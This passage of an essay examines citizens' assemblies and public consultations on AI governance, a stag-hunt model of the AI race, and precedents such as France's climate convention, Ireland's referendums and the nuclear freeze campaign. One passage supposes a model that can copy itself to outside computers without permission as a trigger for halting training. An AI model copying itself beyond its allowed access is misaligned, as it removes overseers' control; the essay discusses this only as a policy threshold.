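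South Korea would be a good place to learn more, since polls there regularly find majorities in favour of building a nuclear bomb. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, about 60% were in favour at first. Support fell below 40% when the questions mentioned a possible consequence, such as economic sanctions or the end of the alliance with the United States, which suggests that many people had not considered these consequences. We can't infer from the survey what South Koreans would decide after studying the question for a month, as they did with two power stations, because they would then also hear the case that American protection is unreliable.

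## Public deliberation about AI, within and across countries

Governments and AI companies have consulted groups of ordinary people about AI since at least 2022. Most asked them how AI products should behave, or what to do about a harm that people already experience. Hardly anyone has given citizens time to study whether, and how fast, companies should build more powerful systems, although pollsters often asked Americans that question in 2026 without preparing them for it.

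The table lists some of the main consultations. The figures for Meta and Anthropic come from Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

| Year | Convened by | Who took part | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta and Stanford | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | What to do about bullying in virtual reality |
| 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Which principles a chatbot should follow |
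| 2023 and 2024 | Meta and Stanford | More than 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should treat users and their data |
| 2024 | Belgian government | 60 people chosen by lot | How the European Union should approach AI |
| 2024 | Taiwan's digital ministry | 447 people | How to stop fraudulent advertisements made with AI |
| 2026 | State of California | Any resident who wants to | How automation affects people's work |
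| 2026 | European Commission | About 150 people from 27 countries | How to strengthen democracy |
| 2026 | Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago | 746 people, each alongside AI agents | How to divide a budget among AI safety priorities |

None of these focused mainly on catastrophic risk or the pace of development. Belgium's question was broad enough to include both, and the Google DeepMind experiment at least covered safety.

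### What governments asked

The Belgian panel met over three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union, to discuss Europe's approach to AI. The timing was poor because negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, in December 2023.

Taiwan asked the public a narrower question and got a more useful answer. In 2023 Audrey Tang, then its digital minister, introduced online forums called Alignment Assemblies with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, according to TIME's *Audrey Tang*. In 2024, fraudsters were using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) to advertise scams. Tang recalls that the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about these advertisements, and chose 447 people to match the population. They talked online in groups of ten, and a proposal went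 forward only if its author persuaded the other nine.

A Taiwanese AI model then combined the proposals from 44 groups into one package. Tang, the minister who convened the assembly, reports that 85% of the members agreed with the package and the rest said they could live with it, that several parties in the legislature supported it, and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The fall also followed a new law that made platforms verify their advertisers, so the assembly deserves credit only to the extent that it shaped the law or made it easier to pass. Some fraudsters may have switched to other kinds of scam, which a count of impersonation advertisements would miss. Still, few citizens' panels on any subject have had a comparable result.

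Tang adds that Taiwan now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk and recruits people whom AI systems have harmed in that way. This works well for fraud, whose victims can describe what happened to them, but not for extinction, which has no victims to recruit beforehand.

Recent American efforts have also focused on everyday experience. In May 2026, California began asking residents how AI automation affects their work, according to a transcript on archive.tw (2026). Anyone in the state can join, so participants may be unusually worried or enthusiastic about AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) also lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah, but gives no results for either.

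The European Commission's panel on democracy discussed AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that members met three times in three months and made 23 recommendations. Their other topics included social media, citizenship education, inequality and crisis preparedness, so they probably had little time for AI.

### What companies asked

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly by having a model judge answers against a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write such a list. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that were popular across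 groups with different opinions, turned them into principles, and trained a small model on the result.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The rest put more emphasis on balanced information and the needs of people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list did about as well on language and math tests as one trained on the company's list, and it was less biased on a test covering traits such as age and disability. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The evidence comes from only one pair of lists, though, and a different expert-written list might have reduced bias just as much.

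The experiment was also not deliberation in Joshua Cohen's sense. Participants voted on each other's statements but couldn't answer them, so nobody had to defend a principle to someone who disliked it. The method is much closer to adding up preferences, though it looks for agreement across groups. Anthropic has also not made it normal practice. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution the company published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

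Participants in Meta's forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab did discuss the issues, in small groups online, much as in *America in One Room*. In 2023 they generally accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations or sound human, as long as it told users so. Rose, who helped build the programme while at Meta, writes that it has since grown into a consortium of companies that asks people around the world how to design AI.

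It is doubtful that these forums did much to change how Meta makes its rules. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) cites reporting on Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a few people often write such rules in private. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that ran the forums, so she had no obvious reason to play down their effect.

In DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, the organisation's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, identifies three limits to public deliberation paid for by AI companies. The company sets the agenda, the public's advice doesn't bind it, and the process often falls short of normal standards, for example by screening out people who know little about AI. She asks whether deliberation can ever be real oversight when the company it is supposed to govern pays for it.

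Her point about the agenda matters most for catastrophic risk. In Cohen's procedure, members first decide what to discuss, but a company has little reason to let them discuss whether it should delay its next model. There is also an innocent reason to leave that question out. Users know from experience whether a chatbot should remember their conversations, and a company can act on their answer by itself. A company that slowed down alone might only lose its place to a rival. Either way, the question stays off the agenda, and this effect may extend beyond the companies' own forums. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out that AI companies also fund research on sortition and deliberation, and argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on these two ideas.

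OpenAI went no further than Meta. Its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

The Google DeepMind experiment came closest to a consultation on AI safety. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for people to help divide a budget. People discussed it with four AI agents that played other citizens, sent an agent to argue on their behalf, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most people preferred to speak for themselves in the discussion. Sending an agent came second, and closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

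No participant in any version argued with another person, so the experiment is better evidence of whether people would accept AI representatives than of what an informed public thinks about AI safety. In a separate test with invented citizens, an agent had more influence if its owner told it to write at length or be less cooperative. A real process like this would therefore favour people who knew how to instruct their agents.

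Anthis and colleagues also ran 1,000 discussions about swarms of AI agents that break into companies' systems, a danger much closer to loss of control. But the citizens in these discussions were all invented, and the agents representing them reached agreement in the earliest possible round every time, which is a bad sign for a method meant to represent people who disagree.

### A danger with no single public

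Even if Belgium had asked the 60 citizens it consulted how fast AI should develop, they could have advised only Belgium. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. People everywhere else would share the consequences of an uncontrolled AI system but have almost no say over the companies that might build it.

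Chwalisz has more confidence in cities and regions than in global bodies, and mentions more than 150 local examples, from impact assessments to public consultations. A city can decide whether its schools use facial recognition, but it has little influence over a model that a company trains on another continent.

A national assembly would have more power if it sat in a country where major AI companies are based. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 citizens who would train for three months, serve for two years, and select three constitutions for AI models. The scheme ties these constitutions to federal contracts, which would give companies a reason to adopt one. This could work for governing how American models behave. But the members would choose among constitutions drafted by AI companies and others, so they would depend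 heavily on whoever supplied the options. A chatbot's constitution also wouldn't limit how quickly its maker may build the next one.

The Global Assembly of 2021 is the main attempt to consult the whole world through one panel. Its organisers wanted to know how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local organisations found candidates in each. A second lottery chose one person per place. The 100 members met online for about 68 hours, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

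In a 2023 report, Nicole Curato and colleagues were fairly positive about how the assembly's members treated each other and what they learned, but found little sign that the declaration had affected the negotiations. The organisers had a tight timetable, and the members continued to meet after the conference ended. The assembly is therefore good evidence that people from very different countries can discuss a global danger together, but it doesn't give much reason to expect governments to listen to them.

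In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) report that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed the launch of a permanent successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, in 2024. They say climate was its initial subject and deliberation on AI was planned for early 2026. Both authors help run the assembly, so their optimism about its influence should be discounted somewhat. None of the three countries named is home to a leading AI company.

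The assembly also supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Other supporters of the campaign include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and groups in India, Uganda and Latin America. The campaign presented a white paper in Geneva in July 2026, around the UN's dialogue on AI governance, and at the end of that month it sent recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign is still a plan for consulting the public, so it doesn't yet provide evidence of what the public thinks.

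### The calls to slow down

The question of pace became much more prominent in September 2026, when people inside the AI companies raised it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes two of his former colleagues who supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

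Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed: companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards, and they would coordinate with China where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. But Amodei would not let democratic countries slow down by more than America's lead over China, and Altman stressed that pacing does not mean stopping.

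Neither government welcomed the idea. President Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry objected to fearmongering, partly because Amodei also wanted to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

Tang and Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, responded by proposing a world citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of frontier AI development. Landemore had made a related proposal with Tang and Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). The 2026 essay adds an explanation of why the companies can't simply agree to slow down and why an assembly might help them do it.

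Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down. Ending the race between the countries would remove that argument, but companies would still have commercial reasons to race, since a firm that releases the best model first gains customers.

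### Whether the race is a stag hunt

The proposal rests on the claim that the AI race is a stag hunt, a kind of game that Landemore and Tang take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will leave for a hare. In AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country can get by racing.

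Suppose that holding back pays 4 if everyone does it and 0 if anyone else races, while racing pays 3 whatever the others do.

| | Everyone else holds back | Someone else races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If a company thinks there is a probability *p* that all the others will hold back, its expected payoff from holding back is 4*p*. This is more than the 3 it would get from racing only if *p* is above 75%. With one rival that it thinks is 90% likely to hold back, it should hold back too. With five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, and the expected payoff falls to 2.4. The company should then race, even though it thinks each rival is very likely to cooperate and would prefer a slowdown. Holding back would be worthwhile only if it thought each of the five was more than 94% likely to do the same.

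Assuming independence may overstate the problem. Companies watch each other, so if four hold back, the fifth may be more likely to do so too. If the five always acted together, the chance that all of them hold back would stay at 90%, which is enough. Public commitments and shared inspections could help by making each company's decision depend more on the others' decisions and by raising trust in each company.

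In a stag hunt, players will cooperate without being forced if they have good reason to believe that the others will too. Landemore and Tang call this assurance, and say that it requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Evaluators inside the companies could provide some verification, but a rival government would have little reason to trust their reports, because the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use. A world assembly would be the independent witness.

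The argument fails if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. One change to the table is enough to create this dilemma. Suppose the payoff for racing while everyone else holds back is 5, because the winner gets a huge market or a military advantage. A company certain that its rivals would hold back would then race, since 5 is more than 4, and no witness could change its mind. It would need to face a penalty, and if inspectors caught half of all cheats, that penalty would have to be greater than 2 to make racing the worse choice.

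Landemore and Tang assume that racing alone is worth less than a shared slowdown because it gains only "a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, the leader included". Whether that is true depends on how dangerous the leader believes racing is. If a shared slowdown is worth 4, and racing alone is worth 5 when it ends safely and 0 when it ends in disaster, racing is worth less than the slowdown only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. If a disaster counts as −20, because it kills the racer's own population too, the threshold falls to 4%. These numbers are invented, but any such calculation has a similar threshold.

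People who agree about the structure of the race can still disagree about which game it is if they disagree about the danger. Hubinger's estimate would make it a stag hunt for anyone who counts a disaster as −20. Trump thinks the warnings are exaggerated, and *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". For someone with that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' chief executives may well be in a stag hunt while their governments are not. That would fit what happened in September, when the executives quickly agreed with each other and the governments refused. It would also be a serious problem for the proposal, because the two governments are the players who most need assurance.

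Repeated play can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals who expect to face each other for decades may hold back because cheating would restart the race. But this works only if the threat of retaliation matters to them, and it will not matter much to someone who believes that the first country to build a vastly superior AI wins for good.

An assembly could still matter by changing what leaders believe, or by raising the political risk of ignoring the danger. If a thousand people from every region studied the evidence and most concluded that nobody should race, a president would find it harder to call the fear a fringe opinion. This role is more modest than that of a witness, but it doesn't depend on the race being a stag hunt.

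### Who could sit in a world assembly

A random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion about as precisely for the world's eight billion people as for a country of eight million. In a conversation published by moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, Tang says that randomly chosen groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same things. But Tang also notes that most people would never be invited, and therefore wants local meetings at every level.

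But governments think in terms of countries, and a small assembly would leave many countries out. In a simple random draw of 100 people from the world's population, a country as large as Germany would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting no member. The United States would have about four members and China about seventeen. American voters might reasonably ask why an assembly that is 96% foreign should decide how fast American companies develop AI. The best answer is that everyone would bear the risk, but people seldom accept that argument when it means giving up a lead.

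Including people from autocracies is harder. A global assembly on AI would need Chinese members, because China has about a sixth of the world's people and its government would never trust an assembly that excluded them. But a Chinese citizen who publicly called for limits on a state-backed AI programme could face punishment at home. If Chinese members could not speak freely, the US government would have good reason to dismiss their votes as the Chinese government's. Secret ballots would help protect members when they voted, but they would still have to give their reasons aloud during the discussion. The 2021 Global Assembly did include Chinese members, but it discussed climate change, on which their government was already making international promises.

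Landemore's own earlier plan, published in August 2026, would have involved far more people. AI companies would first ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, in groups with AI facilitators. National assemblies and referendums would follow, and the UN would convene a final global assembly. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

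She chose this order because she thinks there may be only a few years left, and she acknowledges its weaknesses. People who use chatbots don't represent humanity. The models that would summarise their answers also have unusual values. *The Economist* compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any of those societies. The companies would also be running a consultation on how to govern themselves. The September proposal avoids this by making the assembly independent of the companies, but it loses the quick access to a billion users that made the August plan feasible.

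### What the members could verify

Even if the organisers solved all these problems and both governments accepted the assembly's recommendation of a slowdown, the members could not tell whether anyone was complying. They couldn't inspect a data centre or recognise a secret training run in its records, so they would have to rely on technical inspectors. The Korea Times lists verification against covert development among the things a slowdown would have to allow time to build, which implies that nobody has it yet.

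Governments might not need a citizens' assembly as a witness if the inspectors were good enough. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let each country send inspectors to the other's sites, and each side trusted what its own inspectors saw without involving a neutral public. If the inspectors were not good enough, citizens who relied on their briefings could hardly be more certain than they were. An assembly might notice when inspectors contradicted each other or refused to answer questions, but it could not find what they had missed.

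Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests that a citizens’ assembly is better placed to say how much risk is acceptable than to diagnose a technical incident. Diagnosis takes speed and specialised knowledge, and may involve information that is dangerous to share with a large group. An assembly is also well placed to set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and to judge afterwards whether officials kept to them.

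Under this plan, a world assembly might decide that a company must stop training a model whenever two independent teams find that the model can copy itself to outside computers without permission. Inspectors would report whether that had happened, and if it had, governments would have to stop the company. A year later, the assembly could ask why one company had been allowed to continue.

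## How public judgement reaches those who decide

A world assembly could set such a limit, but only governments could enforce it, and governments often set aside the advice of panels they convened themselves. Uptake is the extent to which those in power adopt or respond to what a deliberating public recommends. It tends to be low because ministers depend on voters who never heard the evidence, and because a panel has no votes or money to hold ministers to their promises. A French president nevertheless made an unusually large promise to one such panel.

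### The French climate convention

In 2018 a planned rise in fuel tax set off the Yellow Vest protests, and the French government withdrew the increase. The following April, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate of 150 people chosen by lot. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* describes a narrower promise, covering only the most successful proposals. The philosopher Charles Girard points out in Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens' Climate Convention* (2021) that the prime minister's letter committed the government only to a public response. Under the French constitution only parliament votes on laws, so Macron could not have guaranteed that any bill would pass.

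The members met over seven weekends to work out how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Lawyers helped them write their ideas as legal texts. Most of the experts who addressed them favoured a carbon tax, but the members refused to propose a national one. In June 2020 they handed over 149 proposals, including ones to make owners renovate badly insulated homes, ban advertising for the most polluting products, and end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours.

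Macron rejected three proposals, including a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a tax on dividends, and accepted the other 146. Many of these became weaker after ministers negotiated with industry. The Climate and Resilience Law of 2021 banned domestic flights only where the train takes less than two and a half hours. According to *An Analysis of the Climate Bill* by Foulon and Delage, this affected five routes.

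Macron had also announced a referendum on whether the constitution should say that the Republic "guarantees" the protection of the environment. Senators objected to that word because it might oblige the state to succeed and not merely to try. Both houses had to pass the same text before the referendum could be held. They did not agree on one, and the government abandoned the referendum in July 2021.

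The members had already rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 at their last meeting, in February 2021 (Natura Sciences, 2021). But they gave 7.7 to the idea that such conventions could improve French democracy.

### How many proposals survived

In early 2021 the government counted 75 measures as carried out and 71 as under way, together making up all 146 that Macron had accepted. Outside assessments were less favourable. Foulon and Delage reviewed the bill as it stood that May. A month later the political scientist Dimitri Courant, who had observed the convention, published his own count in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021). *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gives the most recent count.

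| | Adopted as proposed | Changed or adopted in part | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foulon and Delage, May 2021 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The two counts from 2021 agree on how few proposals survived intact, but differ on when a weakened proposal stops counting as the same one. For example, the members wanted to ban advertising for many polluting products, but the bill banned it only for fossil fuels. Foulon and Delage list this as a narrower version of the measure, while Courant writes that the bill left the ban out.

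Money causes similar disputes. The members asked for an extra €1.1 billion a year for railways until 2027. The government announced €4.75 billion, but Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental groups, found that only €650 million of it was new investment. Whether the government adopted the proposal therefore depends on whether one counts the full €4.75 billion or only the new investment.

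Counts also depend on which laws they include and when they stop. The climate bill contained no tax on heavy cars, but parliament had already put one in the 2021 budget, starting at 1,800 kg, not the 1,400 kg members wanted. Measures can also be repealed later. The 2021 law required every urban area with more than 150,000 people to restrict its most polluting vehicles. In April 2026 both houses voted to abolish these zones (Clubic's *En supprimant définitivement les ZFE, la France fragilise la transition* (2026)). The Constitutional Council struck down the repeal because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill (Public Sénat's *Loi de « simplification » : le Conseil constitutionnel censure la suppression des ZFE*). Another repeal attempt in October ran out of debating time (LCP's *ZFE* (2026)).

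The 2025 count is probably the best guide, since some measures took years to introduce. It suggests that the convention had more influence than its disappointed members believed. But every count gives a minor labelling rule the same weight as compulsory home renovation, and the government's own assessment was that the bill would not achieve the 40% cut. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred proposals that used incentives to those that used regulation. Climate assemblies tend to be more willing to regulate than governments are, so this preference removed much of what was distinctive about the citizens' plan.

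Courant thinks committing to a referendum on the whole report would have prevented this. The members voted against putting most of their proposals to a referendum because they feared voters would reject them. Courant cites studies suggesting that almost all would have passed, and some members later regretted their choice. But those studies measured opinion before any opponent had paid for a campaign, so the members' caution was reasonable.

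### Ireland's referendums

Ireland can amend its constitution only by referendum, so when a citizens' assembly there recommends an amendment, it is clear how the decision would be made. Social Europe's *The case for a global climate assembly* cites the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion as successes for this reason. The assembly that considered same-sex marriage met from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. It backed same-sex marriage with 79% in favour, and 62% of voters agreed in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access to abortion. A parliamentary committee studied its report, and in 2018 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

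These are the strongest cases of citizens' panels leading to major change, but Irish politicians were selective too. Only three of the first convention's roughly 40 recommendations reached a referendum. Voters don't always agree with assemblies either. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% rejected the convention's proposal to let younger people run for president. In 2024 they heavily defeated two amendments on family and care that began in an assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the vote on that amendment doesn't show what people thought of the original.

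A referendum is much better suited to a question like abortion, which voters can answer with yes or no after months of public argument, than to 149 climate measures. Voters would have to accept or reject all the measures together, or answer so many questions that few people could study each one.

### The duty to reply in Brussels

The Brussels region promised less than Macron did. In 2023 it set up a permanent climate assembly, with up to 100 new members chosen by lot for each cycle. Each cycle's members choose the theme for the next. The government has promised to examine every recommendation and respond after three months, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent climate assembly in Brussels*. A committee of former members then monitors what ministers do (for a year, according to a Scottish Parliament case study).

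Ministers have fulfilled their duty to respond at least once. The first Brussels climate assembly made recommendations on housing in 2023, and a year later two ministers met about thirty citizens to report on progress (Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report*). The duty makes it harder to drop a proposal quietly, but a government can fulfil it by rejecting everything and giving reasons. Acting on recommendations also requires a working government, and after the regional election of June 2024 the parties took well over a year to form one. Caretaker ministers can answer recommendations but can hardly start new policies.

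Regular meetings let later members learn from earlier replies. The fourth cycle of the Brussels citizens' climate assembly began in October 2026 with about 65 residents. They are discussing digital technology, including AI, and will report in February 2027 (Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

Paris has tried negotiation instead, through workshops in which citizens, politicians and civil servants turned 43 recommendations into 20 measures, according to DemocracyNext. When officials called an idea unworkable, the citizens were there and could argue back. But outsiders cannot tell which concessions the citizens made willingly.

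### Lafont's objection

The complaint so far has been that governments ignore assemblies, but Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving assemblies the power to decide would require all other citizens to defer blindly to the few who took part.

Suppose that 60% of a country opposes a measure, and that in a perfectly representative assembly, opposition falls from 60% to 30% as members study the question. If no members moved the other way, half of the original opponents still oppose the measure. So even if the country as a whole would have shifted in the same way, an opponent who wasn't in the assembly cannot know whether she would have changed her mind. If the government acts on the assembly's vote, she has to obey a law because other people were persuaded by an argument she never heard.

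Girard adds that a second assembly with the same starting opinions might reach a different conclusion. He also thinks it makes no sense to ask what the whole public would decide under the same conditions, since millions can't deliberate the way 150 people can.

One reply to Lafont is that citizens often defer to others, including judges and members of parliament. She can answer that voters choose members of parliament partly for their stated views and can remove them, while members of a citizens' assembly have made no promises and lose their role when it ends. This difference matters a good deal if the assembly makes law, but much less if it only advises a parliament that voters can vote out.

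Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) argues that citizens need not defer blindly even to a legislature chosen by lot. If that legislature shared power with an elected chamber, its bills would face public scrutiny there. Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference. Publicity alone deals best with the informational kind. Citizens can follow a debate closely and still have no power over its result, so the elected chamber's veto is a more important part of the proposal than public scrutiny.

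Fishkin, who invented the Deliberative Poll, would rather bring deliberation to everyone. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national holiday before elections, when the state would pay each citizen $150 to spend the day discussing the issues. He admits his solution is elaborate and expensive. If 100 million Americans came, the payments alone would cost $15 billion.

Lafont suggests that citizens' assemblies should address the public. Their members could explain what changed their minds, and other citizens could use those reasons to challenge the government or their own earlier opinions. The Irish assemblies came close to this, because the public then voted in referendums.

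### What other citizens make of an assembly

Lafont's suggestion works only if people hear about an assembly and take it seriously. French polls found that about two-thirds of people had heard of the climate convention by June 2020, and about three in five thought it a legitimate source of recommendations. In Northern Ireland, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien (2020) found that people were more willing to accept an assembly's decisions if they saw its members as people like themselves.

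The best evidence on learning comes from Oregon, where panels of about two dozen voters each spent several days studying a ballot measure, and the state printed their findings in the guide it posts to every voter. In 2010 one panel examined a measure that required longer prison sentences for some crimes. John Gastil and colleagues (2018) found in a survey experiment that reading the panel's statement sharply reduced support for the measure. Kristinn Már and Gastil (2020) found that such statements corrected factual mistakes even when the facts didn't suit readers' political views. Even so, the 2010 measure passed comfortably, probably in part because many voters never read the statement.

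Voters can also trust a citizens' assembly instead of learning about the issue themselves. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system, and 57.7% of voters backed it the next year, just short of the 60% the government required. Fred Cutler and colleagues (2008) found that some supporters knew little about the system but liked the fact that ordinary citizens had chosen it. Lafont would call that deference to the assembly, although these voters were free to reject its proposal.

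### The nuclear freeze campaign

Citizens can also make demands of governments that haven't asked for their advice. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. An organiser interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* recalls that an earlier version of this idea "cut through the whole complexity" of the debate about arms treaties. That November, 59 of 62 towns in part of western Massachusetts voted for a freeze, although many of those towns also voted for Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

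The campaign then spread across the country. Ten states and 37 cities and counties held votes in 1982, in which 30% of American voters could take part (Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*). Nine of the ten states voted in favour, though none of the votes could bind the federal government. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York.

Congress responded only partly to the freeze movement. In December 1982 it withheld money to build the new MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but voted the same month to release money for the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. A year later, Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze.

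Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed nuclear policy anyway. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, argues in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration* that it did. Historians of Reagan mostly give it a small role, and many accounts that give it a larger one come from former activists, as Peterson observes in *Peace through strength…* (2011). Conservatives tend to credit Reagan's military build-up with forcing Soviet concessions. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) gives more weight to Reagan's alarm in late 1983, when a NATO exercise frightened Moscow.

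In spring 1982 the White House was worried enough about the anti-nuclear campaign to set up a group of officials from several departments to counter its influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. Reagan acknowledged that protests in Europe, which put pressure on allied leaders, made him more willing to reconsider placing missiles there (Macmillan). In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so Gorbachev's rise can't explain every change in American policy.

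The case that public pressure shaped the treaties themselves is weaker. American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983 despite huge protests, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remove them in 1987, after Gorbachev had made large concessions and the freeze campaign had faded. The movement probably made it politically damaging for Reagan to refuse talks, but it is much less likely to have determined what the talks achieved.

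### Protest in a deliberative system

A march of 750,000 people is not deliberation in Joshua Cohen's sense, since the marchers do not expect to change their minds. In *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy*, Jane Mansbridge and colleagues (2012) argue against holding each part of a democracy to that standard. They would judge whether the whole system of parliaments, media, campaigns and everyday talk produces informed decisions, mutual respect and the inclusion of everyone affected. Each part can do a different job, so a protest that offers no argument may still contribute by forcing others to argue about something they had ignored.

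The nuclear freeze campaign successfully moved nuclear strategy from specialist journals to church halls and more than 150 town meetings in Vermont, where residents could debate the resolution before voting. It also simplified the question. New Jersey asked voters whether they supported a mutual freeze, but not the harder question of what to do if the Soviet Union cheated or already had an advantage in Europe. Even when a slogan gets people to start discussing such problems, someone still has to hold the discussion.

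David Owen and Graham Smith (2015) object that the systemic view sets too low a standard, since a system might count as deliberative even if hardly any citizens deliberated within it. The objection has some force, because almost any disruption might improve a later debate. Defenders of a protest should therefore be able to name the missing argument or excluded group that it brought in. The Yellow Vests meet this standard, because their protests drew attention to what fuel tax cost people who had to drive, and a convention then spent nine months looking for fairer policies.

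Mansbridge and colleagues also write that a system can fail when its parts become so disconnected that good reasons in one never reach another, which is roughly what Courant saw in France. It can also fail when they are so tightly connected that nobody corrects a mistake. A president who really passed every proposal without a filter would have run that risk.

### What would count as public consent to superintelligence

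In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for public judgement to be a condition of policy. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* demands a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Its first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)).

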